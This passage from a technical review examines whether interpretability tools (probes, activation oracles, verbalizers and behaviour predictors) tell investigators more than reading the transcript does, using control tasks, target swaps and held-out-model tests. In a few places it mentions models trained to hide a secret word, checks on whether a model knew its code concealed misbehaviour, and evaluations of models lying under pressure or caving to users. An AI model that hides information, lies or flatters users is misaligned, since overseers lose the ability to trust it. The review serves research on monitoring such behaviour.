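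They took activations from ELMo, a language model of the time, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Grammar is no help with this task. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word from its activation and memorising the tag that goes with it. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

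selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The simplest probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's result on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar, because the network learned random tags almost as well. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on real tags.

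Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The simplest probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify from the first layer.

Later researchers disputed what a control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve one by returning the tag each word had in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. In its experiments, control tasks ranked one type of probe as the least selective, while another test suggested the opposite. Control tasks remain in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents them as a baseline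 for probes.

A language model used as an explainer has a further advantage over a probe because it already has many of the answers that a probe has to learn from its training data.

### Taking the activations away

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, by Millicent Li and colleagues, tests how much this matters for LIT and Patchscopes. The explainer had to supply six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The target and the explainer were both versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

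In the simplest control, an ordinary copy of Llama received the original text and the question, but no activations. If the test required information from inside the target, this copy should have done worse. The table gives the share of questions each method answered correctly. The last column comes from a second control, described below.

| Fact to name | LIT | Patchscopes | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
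|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The text-only model tied with LIT and easily beat Patchscopes. When Millicent Li's team reran Patchscopes with its jobs in a different order, its average rose to 0.49, still well below 0.64. With Ministral, another model of similar size, the text-only average was 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

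LIT did better on the two questions about athletes, but the scoring may explain this. An answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and the ordinary model often took longer to give its answer.

The test also scored every method against the true facts rather than what the target would have said, so an explainer lost no points for ignoring the target's mistakes.

### Recovering the text

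The text-only control doesn't show whether an explainer could get the text from activations alone, so the researchers trained another model to turn activations back into the words that produced them. With the activations for every token, it recovered the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the original. With only the last token's activation, the best version scored 13. It reproduced the phrase "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" but changed the date to September 23, 2003.

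They then gave the text reconstructed from all the activations to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy did about as well as the one given the original text, as the table's last column shows. LIT's average score therefore requires no information from the activations beyond the words of the prompt.

This doesn't prove that LIT works by recovering the text, because an explainer might reach the same answer by reading the target's own knowledge of New Zealand. The score can't distinguish between these two explanations on questions like these, where the target and the explainer have the same knowledge.

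### When the target and explainer know different facts

To test whether explainers report on the model or on its input, Millicent Li's team gave the target model facts that the explainer didn't have. They invented 72 people, each with a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport, and trained the target on 500 short biographies and interviews about each person. They then gave the target only "My name is" and a person's name, and the explainer had to state the facts from the target's activations.

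The data came in three versions. In the original, the facts fitted the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the shuffled version, he came from France and liked skiing. In the fantasy version, even the names and countries were invented, and Gravos Brixuna of Veloria played Zephyrball.

| Version of the facts | Countries right, text only | Countries right, LIT |
|---|---|---|
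| Original | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% |

LIT was probably guessing a country from each name instead of reading the target's knowledge. In its answers about the shuffled target, 94% of the countries matched the original facts, though the explainer had trained on neither set. This is in effect a target swap in which the second target is the explainer itself, and the answers followed the explainer. The original facts alone would not have shown this, because LIT does twice as well on them as the text-only model and so seems to be reading the target's knowledge.

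Patchscopes scored higher on the shuffled facts, naming 24% of sports and 27% of board games correctly, but it produces 32 answers to each question and gets credit if any is right. A text-only model with the same number of attempts scored 19% on both.

The researchers also reversed the arrangement, pairing an explainer that had learned some fantasy facts with a target that had learned none. A faithful explainer should have scored zero. LIT averaged 27% across the six kinds of fact, compared with 24% when the target had learned them too. Each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses account for part of both scores, but whether the target knew the facts made no visible difference.

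The zeros for the fantasy version are harder to interpret. When completing sentences about the invented people, the target got between 50% and 92% of the tokens right, depending on the kind of fact. But it may not retrieve a person's favourite food when it reads only their name. In a larger version of the data, a simple probe trained on the activations found between 18% and 38% of the facts. The explainer may have failed partly because the activations contained little of this information.

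The researchers suggest that future tests use questions that the target and explainer answer differently. If the explainer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it is probably reading them. This applies disagreement items to an explainer and its own target.

### Secrets that are not in the prompt

In response to this work, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built their own version of the test, with 100 people and facts that did not fit the names. Their activation oracles named about 14% of the facts for open models, while untrained explainers named about 5%. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle named 35%. The oracles had never trained on activations from a model that knew these people.

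Some of the improvement could have come from better guesses about common foods and sports. The researchers could check this with a target swap, in which they run the same oracle on activations from a copy of the target that never learned the facts and see how far the oracle's score falls.

They also tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one set, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a different word without ever saying it. The oracle received activations from prompts that did not contain the word, and named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. An oracle that named the same word for all 20 models could be right for only one, or 5%. Recovering the prompt would not help either, so the oracle must have obtained some information specific to each target.

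### The same words in different situations

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the published oracles on models that had no implanted secret. They call the recovery of nearby text from activations *text inversion*, and they designed several tests in which it would not help.

In one of these, the target worked on pairs of problems, one complete and one with a fact missing. The complete problem might give the length and width of a swimming pool, and the incomplete one only its floor area. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases from the target's reasoning on complete problems, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The oracle then received activations for the same words, produced while the target was working on an incomplete problem instead of a complete one.

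The oracle's verdict on whether information was missing was the same in 53 of the 54 cases. It also reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing. The activations for the neutral phrases may not have recorded the target's confusion, so these results could reflect a limit of the activations as well as of the oracle.

Another control was to run the oracle with no activations. On politically sensitive topics that Chinese models tend to lie about, its answers were as good or better without them. The oracle was a retrained copy of the Chinese model Qwen, so it already had the facts, and the retraining seems to have made it more likely to state them.

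The oracles did sometimes find information that wasn't in the text. On multiple-choice questions about why the target had changed course in its reasoning, the oracle was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the same few words. But there were only 15 questions, so the oracle's lead was about three answers. When the researchers slightly altered a target's activations to make it talk like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it showed in the target's writing.

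In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target's reasoning into two parts and write a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. With these questions and other changes, the oracle's score on a new set of tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. But they call the gain in capability marginal, and report that the oracles still often invent details.

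In one of their results, an oracle beat a text-only baseline at explaining why a target was about to change course. The original oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5 with activations for the last 50 tokens, which was better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text. Qwen3-8B is a small model, though, and a stronger model might have done as well with the same text.

### Testing the tools on ordinary behaviour

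The largest comparison with a strong reader is in the study by Karvonen and colleagues that also found no self-advantage in an explainer swap. Adam Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles, so the comparison is partly a test of his own tool.

CHIVE is an automated pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour and tests what caused it. For the evaluation, a target answered 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, picked out surprising behaviours and ran about 10 to 15 experiments on each, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. A separate check scored how well the experiments supported the proposed cause. A complete investigation cost about two dollars.

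The experiments supplied the 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B mentioned earlier, each stating that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and gave the probability that the claim was true, first with no tool and then with up to five uses of one of three tools.

- An activation oracle answered the predictor's questions about a chosen part of the conversation.
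- A *natural-language autoencoder* wrote a free-form description of the activation at each token the predictor selected.
- A sparse autoencoder listed the most active features at each selected token, with a short description of each feature.

The researchers scored the predictions by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a predictor gives true claims probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 and false claims 0.6 and 0.2, the true claim ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

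AUROC can reveal information that accuracy does not. In a test of whether a target was giving in to a user's opinion, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle almost always answered "no", so its accuracy was 0.50. But it gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, and its AUROC was 0.83. They suggest that this bias toward "no" explains the near-chance results that Jakkli and colleagues reported on a similar task. But those results were also AUROCs, and were about 0.60 even with the target's whole response, so differences between the tasks or models are a more likely explanation.

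The table shows the AUROC on the Gemma claims for Opus and two other predictors.

| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (conversation only) | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly hurt Gemini. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool uses or tokens made no reliable difference, nor did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve the prompts and settings.

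### Why the tools added nothing

The tools did affect the predictor's verdicts. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Some of the changes were for good reasons. In an earlier run, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions didn't suggest that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so the predictor lowered the probability that the reminder would matter from 50% to 25%. The reminder made no difference.

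In another case, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor therefore lowered its estimate of the chance that changing the default would matter, and switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

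The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never connected them. Opus checked the descriptions for 479 true claims and found only three cases where they directly stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Weaker clues to a connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Used alone, these clues separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to predictions made from the conversation changed the AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what a reader could already see in the conversation.

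This helps explain why the same kinds of tool can succeed on models trained to hide something. A model with a secret word has that word in its activations even when the prompt contains nothing like it, so an investigator can look for content that didn't come from the prompt. But the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so the reader learns nothing new from an accurate report of it unless the tool also shows that the target is acting on it.

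The tools may therefore give correct information about the target and still add nothing beyond what the conversation already shows. Karvonen and colleagues also note that some claims may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so it is unclear how much the predictions could have improved. They did not let the predictor alter the target's activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. Methods that trace how a model's weights connect a cause to its effect might do better, and so might the same tools if they were trained on this kind of question.

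Investigators may also use such tools to suggest causes that nobody had considered. To test this use, the researchers took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped find the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because of badly matched training data. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. In all four cases, both models listed the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Neither could have remembered the published causes, because their training data ended before the cases appeared.

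Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, often for questions that are hard to settle by experiment, such as whether a model knew its code was concealing misbehaviour. In a post about their results, Karvonen and colleagues write that most of these case studies don't include what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is generally unclear how much evidence the tools added. They recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive until the tools can outperform reading the transcript alone.

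## Can an explainer predict models it was never trained on?

Researchers usually test a trained explainer on questions, datasets or models held out from its training. Only holding out models bears directly on whether the explainer has learned about the target or the task.

Suppose A and B from the first section answer another 1,000 questions of the same kind. The answer-key predictor will score about 85% on both again, and the common-error predictor about 91%. Success on new questions therefore shows only that an explainer did more than memorise the old ones. A new dataset makes the test harder, but an explainer that can solve the new problems, or recognise the difficult ones, will still predict most competent models.

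*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predictors of language models' success, trains predictors on each model's exam results, then tests them on new questions from the same exam and on a different set of tasks. Both tests use the same model whose results the predictor was trained on, so neither shows whether the predictor would do equally well on another model.

Failure on a new dataset is hard to interpret too. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model to predict whether it could answer trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on filling in a missing word in a passage. Adding that task to the training raised the score to 0.85. The target model was the same throughout, so the low score came from unfamiliar material.

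### Varying what the explainer is told

In a held-out-model test, experimenters train an explainer on the behaviour of several targets and test it on another. They can give it no information about the new target, or provide the target's name, sample answers, transcripts or activations. The explainer's accuracy without this information is a task-only baseline, and the gain in accuracy from adding it measures how much the explainer uses it.

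An invented example shows why the rise needs a control of its own.

| What the explainer receives | Accuracy on the new target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% |
| The target's name | 86% |
| 100 of the target's answers to other questions | 89% |
| Another model's answers to the same 100 questions | 87% |

Seeing sample answers from the target raises the explainer's accuracy by 3 points. Sample answers from another model raise it by 1 point, possibly because they show the explainer what the questions are like or which ones are difficult, so only the other 2 points are specific to the target.

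Evidence can also include the target's response to the test question. An explainer that only has to say whether that response is correct can then grade it using its own knowledge of the task.

A model's name helps only if the explainer already has information about that model. Activations are difficult to use because their format differs between models. The activation oracles in the previous section had some success with new targets, but those targets were retrained versions of familiar models.

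### When a model's record describes the situation

*Strangers to Themselves* varies the evidence across nine evaluations of behaviour, such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Each evaluation covers many situations, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates of the behaviour.

Models predicted their own rates of the behaviour with an average correlation of 0.04 from a description alone, and 0.19 when they also saw their measured rates in other situations. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 when given the target's name and the same measured rates. But models predicted their own rates no better from their own measured rates than from another model's. The measured rates seem to have helped mainly by showing which situations bring out the behaviour in models generally.

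The average behaviour of the other models, with no evidence about the target at all, gave a correlation of 0.53. This average had an advantage, because it used other models' measured rates in the very situations being predicted. It also gives an estimate of how much there is to learn about each target:

target-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the target's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.75, the share is 36%.

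The estimates ranged from about 4%, for which exam subjects a model finds hard, to about 97%, for policy violations by AI agents. They are upper limits, since some of a target's peculiarities may be impossible to foresee. On the three evaluations with the largest shares, Claude's correlations were −0.04, −0.12 and 0.22. Models differed most on these evaluations, but a record of the target's past behaviour did little to help predict how.

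### Describing a new model by 100 results

An *assessor* predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, without seeing the model's answer. Training a new assessor for each model requires thousands of that model's results. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, instead trained one assessor on the results of many models. The assessor received a numerical summary of the question's text and the model's results on about 100 reference questions.

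Two experiments held out models that differed substantially from those in training. In one, the assessor was trained on older OpenAI models and tested on four versions of GPT-4. The other held out every model from Anthropic and Meta.

Two comparisons test how much each source of data adds to the combined assessor's accuracy. One assessor learned from the older models' records and received no information about the new model. The other learned only from the new model's 100 results. On questions like those in training, the combined assessor nearly always matched or beat both. It was usually only slightly worse than an assessor trained on the new model's full record.

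Pacchiardi and colleagues scored each assessor on how well it ranked questions for one model at a time. An assessor that learned only that GPT-4 is more accurate than its predecessors would raise every prediction without changing the ranking, so its score would not improve. The 100 results must have helped in some other way. They may have revealed GPT-4's particular strengths, or only that it was a strong model, which would help if strong and weak models struggle with different questions. Giving the assessor another strong model's 100 results instead would help to distinguish between these explanations.

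When both the model and the datasets were new, the combined assessor did worse than one or both of the simpler ones in four of seven tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted, learning patterns that held only in its training data.

### Marking a new model's answers

Xiao and colleagues also tested their predictor of correctness, which was trained on eight target models, on two models not included in its training. The predictor received the question and the model's name and full response.

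| Predictor | Accuracy on Phi-3-mini | Accuracy on Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The target judging its own answers, without training | 68.2% | 87.0% |
| Predictor trained on this target | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Predictor trained on eight other models | 80.0% | 87.1% |

Training on the target's own record gave no clear advantage. But the predictor trained on eight models had about eight times as many training examples as the one trained on a single target, and extra training on the same record did not make up for this. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the eight, a single-target predictor reached 82.2% when trained until it stopped improving, compared with 84.5% for the eight-model predictor.

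*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) avoids this imbalance in a different task, detecting AI-written text. It compares detectors trained on text from six models with detectors trained on text from five, using the same amount of training data for each. Including the tested model in training did not improve the main detector's average score. Xiao's experiment could use the same design.

The predictor's success on new models probably came mostly from judging whether their answers were correct. For Llama-3.1-8B, the general predictor was 72.0% accurate from the question alone, 78.9% when it also saw the chosen option, and 82.0% with the full response. Testing the predictor on Phi-3-mini with only the question would better measure how well it anticipates an unfamiliar model.

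Even when given only the question, the general predictor beat the 70.4% scored by a predictor trained only on Llama's records. Other models' records therefore helped to predict Llama, as we would expect if questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

Predictors transferred less well to new datasets than to new models. A predictor trained on exam questions ranked answers to trivia questions as well as one trained on trivia, with an AUROC of about 0.90 for both. But its predicted probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the predictor trained on trivia. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the trivia data removed most of the difference.

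### Difficulty or self-knowledge?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked whether their predictor captured self-knowledge or "the intrinsic difficulty of tasks". They compared two models with the same architecture but different training data. They trained each model on its own record of right and wrong answers to estimate the chance that it knew an answer. They then examined these estimates on trivia questions that only one model got right.

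| | 650 questions only the first model got right | 826 questions only the second model got right |
|---|---|---|
| First model's average estimate | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Second model's average estimate | 40.9% | 47.7% |

A single scale of difficulty can't produce this pattern, because the same group of questions would be easier for both models. Each model's estimates therefore contained some information specific to that model. The gaps were only 5.5 and 6.8 points, though, and the individual estimates overlapped heavily.

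In an early explainer swap, each of two models was trained to predict both itself and the other. When the first model was the target, both reached an AUROC of 0.863. When the second was the target, it reached 0.872 and the first model reached 0.846. Averaged over the two targets, the advantage of predicting oneself was about 0.013, so most of what these predictors learned was available to either model.

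### Asking the new model follow-up questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, describe a model by its replies to about 50 questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" After the model answers a test question, they record how likely it is to reply "yes" to each follow-up. A simple classifier uses these probabilities to predict whether the original answer was right, without access to the model's internals.

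A classifier trained on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 predicted the 8-billion version's success on reading-comprehension questions with an AUROC of 0.841. One trained on the 8-billion version scored 0.830 on the 70-billion version. Much of this performance came from a single question about the model's confidence in its answer, which alone gave AUROCs of 0.793 and 0.782.

These tests cover only one family, so the classifiers may have learned how doubt appears in Llama models' replies. Sam and colleagues also don't compare the transferred classifiers with a predictor that sees only the test question. A model may be less confident on questions that are hard for every model. If so, its replies would add little to a good estimate of difficulty. Predicting the 70-billion-parameter version's success from the 8-billion-parameter version's replies would test this.

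Another classifier could often identify which size of model had given the replies with near-perfect accuracy. The replies therefore differ between models, but those differences do not necessarily help predict a model's mistakes.

### A forecaster built from its target

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) made their predictor, the *Behavior Forecaster*, from a copy of the target. The forecaster reads one transcript, including the target's written reasoning, and predicts how likely the target is to repeat its answer if asked again and how much removing each part of the prompt would change that answer. To get the true values, the researchers ran the target ten times on each version of the prompt.

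The researchers scored forecasts by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts rank the cases perfectly and about 0 if they are random. With OLMo-3-7B-Think as the target, the forecaster scored 0.57 on repeated answers, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about 0.31 from the same transcripts. On removed parts, the forecaster scored 0.73, GPT-5.4 scored 0.67, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.69. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the forecaster.

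| Version of the forecaster | Effect of removing part of the prompt | Chance of repeating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from the target, reads full transcript | 0.723 | 0.568 |
| Starts from the target, reads prompt and answer | 0.714 | 0.316 |
| Starts from the target, reads prompt only | 0.567 | 0.348 |
| Starts from random weights, reads full transcript | 0.534 | 0.477 |

For repeated answers, the forecaster scored 0.348 from the prompt alone, slightly better than GPT-5.4 and Claude did with the whole transcript. Some of its lead over them therefore came from learning in training which prompts make OLMo inconsistent. Much of the rest came from the written reasoning.

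For removed parts, the reasoning added almost nothing once the forecaster had the prompt and answer. The prompt-only version was also at a disadvantage because the network reads from left to right, so it had to evaluate each part of the prompt before reading the later parts. The two better versions avoided this by reading the prompt a second time at the end. A version that reads only the prompt, twice, would be a fairer baseline.

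Levy and colleagues say an explainer must start from the target's own weights to perform well, but the only alternative they tried was random weights, which contain no knowledge of language. Starting from a different trained model would show whether the explainer needs the target's weights or whether any competent language model would do.

The forecaster also needed further training for new datasets. After training on two datasets, it scored between 0.37 and 0.65 on removed parts in the third, depending on which dataset the researchers held out. Further training on the target's behaviour in the third dataset raised this to between 0.64 and 0.85. The same training raised the scores for repeated answers from between 0.01 and 0.24 to between 0.19 and 0.54.

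The researchers built one forecaster for OLMo and another for Qwen3.5-2B, but they report no test of either on a model it wasn't trained to predict. If OLMo's forecaster also worked on Qwen's transcripts, it would have learned signs of inconsistency that reasoning models share.

### Relatives in the training set

A held-out model is not really new to an explainer that has trained on a closely related model. The A-specialist scores 90% on C, the lightly retrained copy of A from the first section, without having seen any of C's answers. This could look like a general skill at predicting models.

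Sample answers from the new target make the problem worse, because an explainer could use them to find the most similar model in its training set and predict whatever that model did. Its accuracy would rise with more sample answers, but all its predictions would be copied from the training model's record. Experimenters can measure how well this strategy works by running a baseline that only matches and copies.

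Xiao's training set included Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the held-out model Qwen3-32B, but no models from the family of Phi-3-mini, the other held-out model. The result for Phi-3-mini is therefore better evidence that the predictor works on unfamiliar models.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports some tests that hold out one model at a time and others that hold out a whole family, such as removing two sizes of Qwen2.5 from the training set together. Holding out families is safer, but developers' names don't always show which models are related. The models from Google and Writer that shared nearly all their wrong answers would have counted as unrelated because they have different developers. Experimenters should also check how often the new target makes the same errors as each training model.

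### What failure on a new model can mean

An explainer may fail on a new model because it learned something true about its old target, or because it overfitted. Suppose a fourth predictor, the *memoriser*, starts from the answer key and has learned accidental patterns in A's past errors. On 1,000 new questions it predicts 50 errors, no more accurately than if it had picked them at random. About 42 or 43 of these predictions will be wrong and 7 or 8 right, so its accuracy falls from 85% to about 81.5%.

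| Predictor | A, new questions | B, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Common-error predictor | 91% | 91% |
| A-specialist | 90% | 80% |
| Memoriser | 81.5% | 81.5% |

The A-specialist and the memoriser perform almost equally badly on B. New questions for A can tell them apart, because the specialist's real information about A still helps there. Experimenters therefore need to hold out both questions and models in the same study.

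The choice of score can also make a failure look worse than it is. The persona study predicts how often a trait that a model acquired in one subject, such as sports, will appear in another, such as cooking. It uses a score called R²:

R² = 1 − (predictor's squared error / squared error of always guessing the new model's average)

In 72 of 90 tests on held-out models, R² was above 0.5, but in one test on OLMo-3-7B it was −6.81. The predictions in that test typically missed by 14.3 percentage points, while always guessing OLMo's average rate would have missed by about 5, because its rates hardly varied. This is a demanding comparison, because that average is calculated from the results being predicted.

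An explainer trained on several targets can overfit to those models as well as to their questions. Xiao's eight records contain about 80,000 examples of how models handle questions, but only eight examples of how one model differs from another. A predictor may need to train on many more models to learn to recognise a new one's peculiarities from a small sample of its answers.
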